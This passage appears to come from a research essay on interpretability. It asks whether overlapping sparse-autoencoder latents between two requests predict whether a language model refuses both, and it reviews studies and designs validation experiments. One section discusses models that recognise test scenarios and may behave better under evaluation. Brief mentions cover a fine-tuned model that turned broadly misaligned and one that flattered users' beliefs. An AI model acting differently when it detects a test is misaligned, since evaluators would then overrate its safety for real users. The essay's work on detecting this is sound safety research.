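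A model can make different decisions on two inputs even when their signed overlap is close to 1. If two latents have attributions of 5 and −4.95 on one input, and 4.95 and −5 on the other, the overlap is 0.99, but the totals are 0.05 and −0.05, which fall on opposite sides of a threshold at 0. The analyst should therefore also report how far the tested input is from the threshold.

F needs to be chosen with some care because a refusal is more than its first token. Dupre la Tour and Mossing use the log-probability of whole replies. They sample replies to the same prompt, some with the behavior of interest and some without, and subtract one set of attributions from the other. They advise using replies the model wrote. For a new request, the model must then answer first, which removes much of the reason for comparing latents. The analyst can use fixed reply texts instead, but the model might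 never have written them.

### Switching latents off and swapping them

To check an attribution directly, the analyst changes the latent and runs the rest of the model again. Zero ablation sets the latent to 0, and mean ablation sets it to its average over many prompts. Swapping, which researchers usually call patching, gives it the value it has on the other input. In each case, the analyst adds only the change to the activation vector:

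    h' = h + (new value − z_i) d_i

Everything else in h stays the same, including the reconstruction error e. Replacing h with an altered reconstruction would mix the effect of the latent with the effect of losing e.

Swapping is the more useful check for comparing two inputs. In the first readout case, either giving the new input the latent of weight +2 or removing the latent of weight −2 raises its score from −1.1 to 0.9, so either swap alone changes the predicted decision. In the refusal case, the analyst could set the missing refusal latents to their values on the nearest tested request and see whether the model refuses the film script. If it does, those latents are enough to change the outcome. If swapping every mismatched latent makes no difference, the cause may be in the strengths of the shared latents, in the reconstruction error, or at another layer or token.

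There are too many latents to swap one by one, so it helps to estimate the effects first. The estimate for each swap is (t_i − n_i)(d_i · g), where t_i and n_i are the latent's activations on the tested and the new input and g is the gradient on the new input. The analyst can then test the latents with the largest estimates.

The accuracy of such estimates is partly known. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) switched off single latents in four model-SAE pairs, using GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. When switching off a latent had any effect, the gradient predicted the direction of that effect in 91% to 97% of cases.

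An example from Guo and colleagues shows why the check is worth making. Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical method ranked latents by how their activations varied with the output. Switching off the top-ranked latent hardly changed the probability. Switching off the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this altered the activations only about a quarter as much. The gradient closely predicted both results. They picked this example after the main analysis, so it is only an illustration.

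First-order estimates fail when the gradient changes between the latent's current and new values. Dupre la Tour and Mossing give the flat part of a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) as an example. Suppose the probability of refusal is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is 8 and one latent contributes 10 of that. The curve is so flat at 8 that the latent's attribution is only 0.003, but removing the latent lowers x to −2 and the probability from nearly 1 to 0.12. Using x (the log-odds) as the output instead of the probability avoids this particular problem. A more general remedy is integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at several points between the old and new values.

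Even if the estimated effect of each latent is correct, adding the estimates can give the wrong combined effect. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) points out that later computation can make the effects of latents reinforce, suppress or depend on one another. For example, suppose two latents each have an activation of 1 and the output is their sum, capped at 1. Removing either latent changes nothing, but removing both lowers the output to 0. If the output is instead their product, removing either latent lowers it by 1, and so does removing both. The analyst should therefore also switch off or swap latents in groups, especially latents that concern the same subject.

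### How prompt changes affect two safety readouts

Mei and Ma tested how much weighting matters by comparing the latents on a phrase that stayed the same while the rest of the prompt changed. Their redistribution sensitivity score is designed to find the latents that a given kind of change reliably affects.

For each prompt and each kind of change, they wrote variants in five different ways. They first took the 400 latents whose activations changed most on average, ignoring direction. From these, they kept the latents that responded to at least four of the five ways and moved in the same direction in at least 80% of the responses. Of the latents that remained, they selected the set S of up to 20 with the largest changes. For m variants x_v of an original prompt x_0, the score is the average size of the selected changes:

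    score = (1/|S|) Σ_{i in S} (1/m) Σ_v |z_i(x_v) − z_i(x_0)|

Suppose five variants change one latent by +3, +2, +4, +3 and −1, and another by +5, −5, +4, −4 and +5. The second latent changes more on average (4.6 against 2.6 in absolute value), but only three of its five changes go in the same direction, compared with four of five for the first. Mei and Ma's rule therefore keeps the first latent and drops the second.

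The table shows the results for 1,000 prompts and 27 SAEs across eight models. Mei and Ma scaled each SAE's scores to average 1 across the six kinds of change.

| Change to the prompt | Jaccard index with the original | Redistribution score |
|---|---|---|
| Added irrelevant text | 0.38 | 1.47 |
| Added competing task | 0.36 | 1.34 |
| Added instruction on how to respond | 0.39 | 1.20 |
| Format wrapper, such as "Prompt:" | 0.38 | 1.16 |
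| Extra punctuation | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Replaced word, such as a name | 0.78 | 0.31 |

Averaged over the SAEs, the first four kinds of change had a higher mean score than the last two for every prompt. On variants that Mei and Ma had not used to select them, the selected latents moved in the expected direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for random latents from the same 400 candidates.

To find out whether these changes affect a decision, Mei and Ma trained two linear readouts to separate harmful from benign prompts. One used the latents of Gemma 3 4B at layer 17 and the other those of Llama 3.1 8B at layer 24. The data were 1,800 prompts, half of them harmful, and only unmodified prompts went into the training. Mei and Ma then froze the readouts and applied them to modified prompts. With a linear readout, the change in score is an exact sum over latents:

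    change in score = Σ w_i (z_i(x_v) − z_i(x_0))

Here w_i is the weight of latent i, and the activations are rescaled. A latent contributes a lot only if its weight and its change are both large. Mei and Ma also use the margin, the distance between the score and the threshold, which is positive when the decision is correct. They count a prompt as a recurrent failure if the readout classified the original correctly but misclassified at least two of ten modified versions.

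The table compares the average size of a latent's contribution across groups of latents, then gives the AUROC for three quantities used to predict recurrent failures. AUROC is the chance that a random failure ranks above a random non-failure, so 0.5 corresponds to guessing.

| | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of latents selected by the redistribution score | 0.240 | 0.370 |
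| Contribution of unselected latents with matching weights | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| Contribution of latents with the largest weights | 0.110 | 0.188 |
| Failure AUROC from the original margin | 0.863 | 0.901 |
| Original margin plus contributions of selected latents | 0.935 | 0.958 |
| Original margin plus contributions of all latents | 0.965 | 0.964 |

The selected latents contributed more than ten times as much as latents with matching weights. Much of this gap results from the selection itself, because Mei and Ma selected latents that changed a lot, and a contribution is the weight times the change. The comparison with the latents that have the largest weights is more informative. The selected latents contributed about twice as much as those, although Mei and Ma did not use the weights to make the selection.

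The failure results are the most relevant to overlap scores. For Gemma, the total unweighted change in activations predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.52, and a cosine-based measure scored 0.49, so the amount the latents changed barely predicted whether the readout would fail. Most of the predictive information came from the original margin, and much of the rest came from the weighted changes of about 20 latents. In Llama, irrelevant text produced recurring changes about twice as large as those from extra punctuation, but the two altered nearly the same share of decisions (7.5% and 7.1%).

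Direction also mattered, because an unsigned score would not distinguish changes that make errors more likely from changes that make them less likely. Compared with small edits, context and wrappers reduced Gemma's margin more on benign prompts and less on harmful ones. They thus shifted the scores toward "harmful", which made errors more likely on benign prompts and less likely on harmful ones.

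An analyst can compute the margin only if they know whether the prompt is harmful. Mei and Ma estimated the contributions from five variants of the same prompt, so they predicted failures on further variants of that prompt, not on unfamiliar requests. The results also varied by layer. Combining the margin with the selected latents gave an AUROC of 0.905 at layer 8 of Llama and 0.806 at layer 16.

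The most important limitation is that Mei and Ma tested a frozen readout rather than the model's own generated behavior. Restoring the selected latents to their original values removed about 72% of the readout's errors in both models, but it changed only the readout's calculation, not the language model. The readouts also predict whether a prompt is harmful, while the analyst wants to know whether the model will refuse it. The two models were pretrained versions without chat training, so the study could not examine refusals.

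### Why readout weights may not match the model

An analyst could instead train a readout to predict refusal from the latents, then weight the overlap by the readout's coefficients rather than by the attributions. This needs no gradients, but the coefficients reflect which latents vary with the output, and the model may not use those latents to produce it.

Suppose latents 1 and 2 always fire together with the same strength, and the model refuses only because of latent 2. The data would look the same if it refused only because of latent 1, so a readout could put all its weight on either latent and fit equally well. But switching off latent 1 would have no effect. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if an intervention moves the activations in a direction in which they never vary in the data, no statistic computed from the activations and outputs alone can determine the size or even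 the sign of its effect. In their tests, nearly all of a typical change lay in such directions, partly because each comparison group contained at most eleven prompts.

They also give an exact formula for the gap between the effect that a linear probe implies and the first-order effect. In words, it is

    gap = curvature + omitted variables − covariance of edit and sensitivity

The curvature term arises when a straight line fitted across prompts has a different slope from the model's average local response. The second term arises when other parts of the activation, such as other latents or tokens, vary along with the latent. The last term arises when the latent fires more strongly on prompts where the model is also more sensitive to it. This term affects ablation but not the addition of a fixed amount.

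The gap was large in practice. For latents selected by a statistical method, the median attribution was only a few percent of the probe's coefficient. When Guo and colleagues switched off single latents, the probe predicted the right direction in only 17% to 35% of cases. Their probe read only the last token, so it predicted no change for a latent that fires only on earlier tokens, which may help explain why it did worse than guessing. It also used one latent at a time, and the gap could be smaller for readouts that fit many latents together, as Mei and Ma's did. Still, the analyst should check a readout's most important latents by ablation before using its weights to judge what the model will do.

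### The same latent with opposite signs

Weights from one task may not apply to another. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which steering (pushing the activations along a chosen direction) had effects that varied between inputs and were sometimes the opposite of what was intended. If latents behave this way, two inputs can share a latent that affects the output differently for each, which would be evidence that the model processes them differently.

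In *PULSE*, Hao, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied which latents are associated with useful examples in in-context learning, where the model sees a few solved examples before the question. For each of 64 questions per dataset, they tried 32 sets of examples and measured how much each set helped the model favor the correct answer. They then compared pairs of sets for the same question, giving a latent a positive weight if it tended to be more active with the more useful set and a negative weight if it tended to be less active.

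They did this for Gemma 2 2B on four datasets, covering news topics, emotions in conversations, restaurant reviews and laptop reviews. For each dataset, they kept the 512 latents with the highest weights and the 512 with the lowest. Many of the latents they kept for more than one dataset had a positive weight on one and a negative weight on another. The last column of the table adds the share of latents that would have mixed signs if every sign were a coin flip, which is 1 − 2^(1−k) for latents kept for k datasets.

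| Datasets sharing the latent | Latents | With opposite signs | Share | Expected from coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 497 | 219 | 44.1% | 50% |
| Three | 64 | 39 | 60.9% | 75% |
| Four | 4 | 3 | 75.0% | 87.5% |

The share rises with the number of datasets mainly because each added dataset is another chance for a disagreement. In each row, the signs agreed only somewhat more often than coin flips would, so a latent's helpfulness on one dataset was only weak evidence that it would help on another. Latent 5435, for instance, had a positive weight for restaurant reviews, where its strongest example described an owner who always smiles. It had a negative weight for emotions, where its strongest example was a string of phrases such as "feeling good, feeling great".

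These signs are associations with useful examples, and Hao and colleagues do not claim that the latents cause the better answers. With only 64 questions per dataset, some of the reversals may be noise. A sign can also flip because the right answer depends on different things in each task, even though the latent has the same effect on the model. The result therefore does not show how often attributions change sign between two requests in a safety test, but it suggests that an analyst should compute attributions separately for each input rather than take them from another task.

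The size of a weight carried over between datasets better than its sign. Hao and colleagues used the sizes to choose examples whose latents resembled those of the question. With four examples per question, a blend of the weighted and unweighted cosines gave an average accuracy of 77.3%, or 76.1% when the weights came from a different dataset. The unweighted cosine over all latents gave 74.7%. The weighted cosine alone gave 73.5%, only 1.3 percentage points more than with randomly chosen latents. Weighting therefore improved the comparison here only when combined with the unweighted score.

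### Whether readable latents are the influential ones

An analyst who inspects mismatched latents usually reads their labels and worries about the latents whose labels sound important. This works only if latents with clear labels are likely to affect the output as their labels suggest.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, compared the interpretability and utility of 90 SAEs, which they trained on three models using five architectures and six levels of sparsity. To measure interpretability, they checked how well automatic descriptions of the latents predicted which texts would activate them. To measure utility, they amplified a latent while the model answered ordinary instructions. Another model judged whether the answer reflected the latent's concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

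The rankings of the SAEs by these two measures had a Kendall correlation of 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs therefore also steered better about 65% of the time. The correlation was highest, at 0.54, in SAEs with about 50 active latents per token. With about 520 or 820 active latents, it was close to zero or negative, though these estimates were too uncertain to show that the relationship reverses.

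Wang and colleagues suspected that latents with little effect on the output were obscuring a stronger relationship between interpretability and steering, so they selected the latents that, when amplified, most changed the model's confidence in its next token. Steering improved considerably, and the average score for Gemma 2 2B rose from 0.13 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 2. But the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, which is not distinguishable from zero.

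The study compares whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether a clearly labeled latent influences the output more than an obscure one in the same SAE. Steering also tests the effect of amplifying a latent, while an overlap comparison concerns latents at their natural strength. The study does show that an SAE's interpretability score is a poor guide to whether its latents are the ones that matter for the output.

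Dupre la Tour and Mossing studied a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information and that had become misaligned more broadly. Using 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned replies, they selected the 100 latents whose attribution differed most between the two kinds of reply. They compared these with the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one. More of the latents selected by attribution could steer a model toward or away from misaligned replies.

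The latent with the largest attribution difference fired most strongly on long arguments about policy and government. GPT-5 described it as political commentary based on those texts. But amplifying it made replies aggressive and incendiary and increased misalignment by 53%. The same latent also ranked first in a second study, of a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't, and amplifying it increased that behavior by 40%.

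An analyst who found this latent among the mismatches between two requests might have dismissed it as a difference in topic. For the few latents with the largest attributions, it is therefore worth examining both the texts that activate each one and how switching it off or amplifying it changes the model's replies.

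## Whether overlap predicts behaviour on new inputs

To learn whether an overlap score predicts what the model does, an analyst has to measure the overlap for many pairs of inputs, record the model's behavior on both inputs in each pair, and check whether the behavior matches more often in pairs with higher overlap. Calibrating the score, repeating it with other training runs and weighting it by each latent's effect do not test this.

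Overlap is useful only if it improves a prediction that already uses wording, topic and the cosine similarity of the activation vectors. For example, a model will usually refuse two drug requests with similar wording, and the requests will usually share many latents, but a count of shared words might predict the refusals just as well. Cosine similarity may be the hardest to improve on, because Bolik and colleagues found that overlap partly follows it.

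No published study seems to test whether feature overlap between two inputs predicts how similarly the model behaves on them. Some studies measure overlap between related inputs but not differences in what the model does with them. Others use features to predict behaviour but do not compare pairs of inputs.

### Overlap between translations

Translations are a natural test because they keep the meaning while changing nearly all the wording. In Gemma 3 27B, Karne found an average overlap of 0.73 between Serbian sentences in the Latin alphabet and the same sentences in Cyrillic, compared with 0.50 between Serbian sentences and their Russian translations. The overlap between the two alphabets stayed high through most of the network and dropped sharply near the output. Karne measured only the latents, so these figures don't show whether the model would answer a request the same way in both alphabets.

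*Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Bogdanov and Huang, 2026) comes closer to testing behavior. Bogdanov and Huang gave five models 250 grade-school math problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, and kept only the problems that a model solved in all six languages. They then trained TopK SAEs with 128 active latents per token on the activations from these solutions, and measured how many of the 128 were active in both languages of a pair. The table gives the range over layers for four of the models. Its last column is from a second experiment, in which they swapped the values of the shared latents between languages.

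| Model | Problems kept | Latents shared between languages | Most likely next token changed by the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 137 | 87–96% | 18–63% |
| Qwen3 4B | 202 | 13–51% | 13–38% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 151 | 11–62% | 17–36% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60 | 4–6% | 9–18% |

In the fifth model, Phi-3-mini, the languages shared between 1% and 17% of latents. Every pair in these data consists of two correct answers, yet the share of common latents ranges from 1% to 96%. A model can therefore solve a problem in two languages with very few matching latents. But the data can't show whether low overlap makes disagreement more likely, because Bogdanov and Huang excluded every problem that a model failed in any language. Some of the low figures may also come from poor alignment, because Bogdanov and Huang compared tokens at equal distances from the end of the solution, and these may belong to different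 steps of the reasoning.

Gemma's high figures are hard to interpret for a different reason. Bogdanov and Huang report that about 90% of its latents match even between different problems, so a 90% match between translations doesn't indicate a shared problem. Part of this match may be an artifact, because they trained the SAEs on standardized activations but used unscaled ones for the main swapping experiment. A few extremely large entries in an unscaled vector could activate the same latents on any text.

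The swap tests whether latents with the same number also have the same function. At layer 15 of Gemma, where the languages shared about 96% of their latents, the swap changed the most likely next token in 63% of cases. The model's output depended heavily on activation strengths, which the Jaccard index ignores.

Bogdanov and Huang mainly report the disruption per swapped latent, measured by KL divergence (how far two probability distributions differ). This per-latent figure can make higher overlap look more meaningful than it is. In Qwen3 1.7B, the share of common latents rose from about 11% at layer 16 to 62% at layer 26, while the disruption per latent fell from 0.042 to 0.0085. But the number of swapped latents also rose, from about 15 to 80, so the total disruption hardly changed (0.62 and 0.68).

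They also trained SAEs with an extra loss term that rewards similar latent activations on all solutions to the same problem. This raised the overlap at nearly every layer but lowered the disruption per latent at only 39 of the 78 layers they tested across the five models. At layer 17 of Llama, the share of common latents rose from 6% to 9%, and the disruption per latent more than tripled. The language model was the same in both cases, so training the SAE differently can raise an overlap score without making the shared latents more interchangeable.

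In Mei and Ma's tests, changes to the prompt altered 4.2% to 9.5% of the decisions made by two safety readouts. Irrelevant text lowered the overlap much more than extra punctuation did, yet in Llama the two altered nearly the same share of decisions. This is only weak evidence about behaviour, because the readouts made the decisions rather than the model itself.

### Whether latents keep their meaning in new settings

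Studies of transfer test whether a latent that identifies a property in one dataset still identifies it in another. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) tested this with answerability, which is whether the model has enough information to answer a question. The study used *Gemma Scope* SAEs with about 131,000 latents, at layers 20 and 31 of an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model.

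Heindrich and colleagues began with 2,000 questions about short passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. Half of the questions had no answer in the passage. They searched for single latents whose value on the last token separated the two halves, then applied the best ones to four other datasets. The first contained similar questions about passages, and the second contained yes/no questions. The third asked for the result of an equation in which a variable might be undefined, and the fourth asked the age of an actor who was either famous or invented.

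On SQuAD, the best latents were about 80% accurate, and linear probes on the full activations were about 90% accurate. Neither method was consistently better on the other datasets. At layer 31, both did well on the equations. A few latents matched the probe on the similar passage questions, and some did well on the actor questions, where the probe did badly. On the yes/no questions, the latents also did badly. At layer 20, both methods were much less accurate on the actor questions, and apparently only one of the top latents did better than guessing.

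When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they found SAE latents with over 80% accuracy on every one, but these were not the latents that the SQuAD search had selected. Combining several latents from the SQuAD search improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not improve transfer beyond the best single latent. Rewording the SQuAD prompt made little difference, so the difficulty was with new kinds of question rather than new phrasing.

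Overlap can be misleadingly low when a model behaves the same way on two inputs. For example, a model might decline to answer both a question about an invented actor and one about an undefined variable, yet represent the missing information with different latents in each case. A "refusal" latent chosen from one kind of request might therefore not identify refusals of other kinds of request.

Transfer tests check what one latent, or a classifier built from several, indicates in a new setting, but not whether two inputs with similar active sets get similar replies. A latent can keep its meaning in every setting and still be only one of 60 active on an input, and the other 59 may determine the reply. Heindrich and colleagues also labeled the questions rather than the model's answers, and a model asked the age of an actor who doesn't exist may well invent an age. Their main results use the latents'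 values before the activation function, so they include information from latents that an overlap score would count as inactive.

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, trained linear classifiers on many latents at once. The input for each text was a list of which latents were on, where a latent counted as on if its activations summed to more than 1 over the text's tokens. In detecting toxic text in several languages, classifiers trained on English had F1 scores 15% to 20% lower than classifiers trained on the language being tested. In a preliminary test, the researchers also applied SAEs trained on text to a vision-language model based on Gemma. The latents were still useful for classifying photographs, including pictures of flowers and Indian dishes.

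These results make it more plausible that some latents respond to content across languages and even images. They are weak evidence about whole active sets, because a classifier can give weight to a few reliable latents and none to the rest, while an overlap score counts all of them.

In one experiment, Gallifant and colleagues predicted the model's own behavior. They had the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B answer factual questions and used another model to grade the answers. A classifier then predicted from the latents on each question whether the answer would be correct. Its F1 score was above 0.80 when the prompt included the right background text, and fell by about 20% when they removed or altered that text. Latents on an input can therefore help to predict what the model will do with it, but the predictions get worse when the prompts change.

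Latents from Gemma 2 2B predicted the 9B model's correctness nearly as well as the 9B model's own latents, and sometimes better. Since a classifier using the 2B model's latents has no access to the 9B model's processing, it probably relied on properties of the question, such as difficulty. An overlap score might predict agreement for the same reason, since two hard questions are both likely to get wrong answers. The score would then still be useful, but it wouldn't be evidence that the model processes the questions alike.

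Gallifant and colleagues also report that the latents generally outperformed the model's raw activations. But the latents were pooled from every token, while the raw baseline used only the last one, so some of the advantage may be due to pooling rather than the SAE.

### Predicting the effects of further training

Latents can also help predict how training on one subject changes performance on others. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three chat models on 817 math examples. Before training, they put two worked solutions in the prompt and recorded the 100 latents that changed most. In Qwen2.5-7B, 57% of the 100 latents found this way were also among the 100 that changed most during fine-tuning. The same method worked less well on the model's raw activations.

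They then measured how strongly worked examples from each subject in MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge benchmark, changed those 100 latents. For every question, they compared the squared difference between the activations with and without the examples:

    score(subject) = average over questions of Σ_i (z_i with examples − z_i without)²

The sum covers only the 100 latents. Performance tended to change more after fine-tuning on subjects with higher scores, with a correlation above 0.7 in all three models. If each of the benchmark's 14 subjects counts as one data point, a correlation of 0.7 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.27 to 0.90, so the relationship may be much weaker or stronger.

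Zhang and colleagues predicted actual performance, so their result is better evidence about behavior than a comparison of latents alone. But they predicted average changes for whole subjects after altering the model, while an analyst with a film-script request wants to predict one decision of an unaltered model. The result supports measuring a small set of relevant latents, but it doesn't show that the full overlap between two requests predicts anything.

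### A latent that marks one input as a test

An overlap score is especially easy to misread when the tested input and the new one differ only in a latent that marks the first as a test. Developers have reported that some models sometimes write in their reasoning that a scenario looks like a test. If a model behaves better when it represents its input as a test, reassuring test results may not apply to real use.

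Suppose evaluators write a harmful request set in an invented company, and the model refuses it. A real user later sends nearly the same request. Both requests activate the same 60 latents, but the evaluators' request also activates a latent that responds to contrived scenarios. Each shared latent has an attribution of 0.05 toward refusal, the extra latent has an attribution of 2, and the model refuses when the total attribution exceeds 4.

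| | Evaluators' request | User's request |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents | 61 | 60 |
| Total attribution toward refusal | 5 | 3 |
| Decision | Refuses | Complies |

The Jaccard index is 60/61 = 0.98, higher than nearly any rewording would score. Containment is 60/60 = 1, because every latent that fired on the user's request also fired on the tested one. Adding more tests wouldn't lower either the pooled or the nearest-input score, even if every test activated the same extra latent. Attribution reveals the difference, with a signed overlap of only 3/5 = 0.60, but the analyst has to compute it on both requests.

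For the film script, evaluators can check the model's behaviour by running the request and reading the reply. That may not work here, because their rerun may contain the same signs of a test as the original. They would need to reproduce the user's setting closely, including the system prompt, the earlier conversation and any tools the model can use.

The analyst can search for such a latent by comparing how often each latent fires in the tests and in a sample of real requests. A latent that fires in 95% of tests and 2% of real requests deserves attention whatever its label. Many harmless latents will also differ, because tests tend to have their own format, length and style. The analyst therefore needs to switch off each suspicious latent in the tests and see whether refusals decrease, then separately switch off other latents of similar strength as a control. If refusals fall from 400 to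 310 with the suspicious latent off but stay near 400 in the controls, the test results probably overstate how often the model refuses users.

A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence, because the dictionary may spread this feature over several latents or leave it in the reconstruction error. The model may also represent the scenario as a test only after it starts reasoning about it, in which case the latents on the last token of the request would not show it. The analyst should therefore examine the reply as well, at least for the tested inputs.

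### An experiment that would answer the question

Testing whether overlap predicts behaviour first requires a behavioural outcome stable enough to compare. One reply per request is too noisy. If a model refuses each of two requests 80% of the time and we sample one reply to each, it will refuse one and answer the other in 32% of cases (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), even though the refusal rates are equal. Researchers could instead sample 20 replies to each request and compare the refusal rates. Judges should read each reply in full without seeing the overlap score.

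The requests also need to produce varied behavior. If the model refuses 95% of them, two requests chosen at random will agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²), and even a useless score will seem to do well. Requests that the model sometimes handles inconsistently, and pairs in which it refuses only one request, are more informative. Bogdanov and Huang's data are an extreme case because the outcome never varies.

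Paraphrases of a request show how much a model's behaviour varies when only the wording changes. *Compared to What?* (2026) examines experiments that test whether changing part of a prompt affects the output. Of 14 results that were significant against the variation between repeated samples, 12 were not significant against the variation between paraphrases. The two tests also used different statistics, so the choice of reference doesn't explain the whole drop. Still, a difference between the model's decisions on a drug request and its film-script version means little if the decision changes just as often when someone rewords the plain request.

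Most randomly sampled pairs would have low overlap, so researchers should draw equal numbers from several bands of overlap. They should also look for pairs with high overlap but low cosine similarity, or the reverse, because without them they can't separate what the two scores predict. The invented results below show how overlap can seem to predict disagreement without improving on the prediction from cosine similarity.

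| | High overlap | Low overlap |
|---|---|---|
| High cosine similarity | 45 of 900 pairs disagree (5%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| Low cosine similarity | 30 of 100 (30%) | 270 of 900 (30%) |
| All pairs | 75 of 1,000 (7.5%) | 275 of 1,000 (27.5%) |

In the bottom row, low overlap goes with nearly four times as many disagreements as high overlap. Within each of the other rows, overlap makes no difference. It looks useful across those rows only because pairs with high cosine similarity usually have high overlap too.

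A regression can make the same comparison with several baselines at once. Let q be the probability that the model agrees on a pair:

    log(q / (1 − q)) = b_0 + b_1 wording + b_2 topic + b_3 cosine + b_4 overlap

Researchers could measure similarity in wording by the share of words the two requests have in common, and similarity in topic by the score a separate text-embedding model gives the pair. They would fit the equation with and without the overlap term and compare the predictions on topics left out of the fitting. For example, they might fit it on drugs and fraud and test it on weapons and harassment. No request should appear in both the fitting and test data, even as part of a different pair. If overlap improves predictions only on the topics used for fitting, it won't help much with an unfamiliar request.

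Researchers should then repeat the whole analysis with dictionaries trained with different random seeds and widths, using settings they fixed beforehand, and report whether overlap improves the predictions for each dictionary.

AUROC measures how well the predictions rank agreeing pairs above disagreeing ones. If adding overlap raises it from 0.80 to 0.85 on unseen topics, overlap contains information that the baselines lack. But AUROC doesn't measure how often high-scoring pairs disagree. For that, the analyst needs calibrated predictions, meaning that about 5% of pairs with a predicted 5% chance of disagreement do disagree. The researchers sampled equal numbers of pairs from each band of overlap, so they would have to reweight the pairs to match real requests before checking calibration.

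### How much 300 agreeing pairs would prove

Suppose the experiment includes 300 independent pairs above the analyst's threshold, and the model agrees on all of them. If the true rate of disagreement among such pairs is p, the chance of seeing no disagreement is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

    (1 − p)^300 = 0.05
    p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

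The result is therefore compatible with a disagreement rate of up to about 1%. At that rate, about 100 of 10,000 new requests above the threshold would get a different decision from their matching tested requests. A single disagreement in the sample would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 pairs with no disagreements.

The upper limit on the disagreement rate depends on whether the pairs are independent. Researchers could make 300 pairs by comparing each of 25 new requests with 12 tested requests, but if the model treats one new request unusually, many of its pairs may disagree together. In the worst case, the sample contains only 25 independent results, and finding no disagreements gives an upper limit of about 11%. Mistakes in judging the replies also raise the limit. If the judges miss a fifth of real disagreements, 300 independent pairs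 that all appear to agree give a limit of about 1.25%.

The 1% limit applies only to pairs that come from the same process as the sample. If 5% of future high-overlap requests use a fictional frame that the sample lacked, the experiment sets no limit for those requests, and the overall rate of disagreement could be as high as about 6% (0.95 × 1% + 5%). The limit also doesn't apply when someone deliberately searches for requests with high overlap and a different outcome. Nor does it apply when an analyst raises the threshold until the last disagreement in the sample disappears, so the threshold has to be chosen using other data.

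The limit also doesn't account for differences between tests and real use if all 300 pairs are tests. A latent that marks inputs as tests could be active on both inputs in every pair, and the model would then behave the same way on both for a reason that doesn't apply to users' inputs.

### Using overlap to choose what to test

The strongest argument for the method is that it could help evaluators decide which inputs to test next. Computing an input's active features takes one pass through the model and the SAE encoder. Testing the model's behaviour on that input may require many long replies and an expert to judge them, especially when the task involves tools. Even an imperfect overlap score could save much of that effort.

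Suppose evaluators receive 10,000 new requests, and the model's decision on 200 of them would differ from its decision on the nearest tested request. The evaluators can test only 1,000. Testing 1,000 at random would find about 20 of the 200 disagreements. Testing the 1,000 with the lowest overlap would find 120 if those requests contained 60% of the disagreements. Beating random selection is a much easier standard to meet than showing that high overlap guarantees agreement, and a mistake usually results only in an unnecessary test.

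A ranking can predict errors well when it includes information about the decision. Mei and Ma ranked modified prompts by the readout's original margin, adjusted for the contributions of about 20 latents. The riskiest 20% contained 89% of the Gemma readout's errors and 93% of the Llama readout's. But this ranking used correct labels and variants of the same prompt, which a plain overlap score can't use. Nobody has yet shown that an overlap score ranks new requests better than cosine similarity does.

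However, the most serious cases may come last in the ranking. In the example, 80 disagreements remain among the 9,000 untested requests, a rate of about 0.9%. Some could involve requests that differ from a tested one by a single decisive latent, like the one that marks a test, and an overlap of 0.98 would put such a request near the bottom of the list. If a single wrong reply could cause serious harm, a rate of 0.9% may be far too high, and the evaluators can't use the score to find the remaining cases.

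Evaluators can reduce this problem by also testing a random sample of high-overlap requests. Testing 200 of the other 9,000 would give them about an 83% chance of finding at least one of the 80 disagreements. If they found one, they could look for the latents responsible and search the remaining requests for the same difference. If they found none, the 95% upper limit on the disagreement rate among the untested requests would be about 1.5%, which is too high to justify skipping tests where a rare failure matters.
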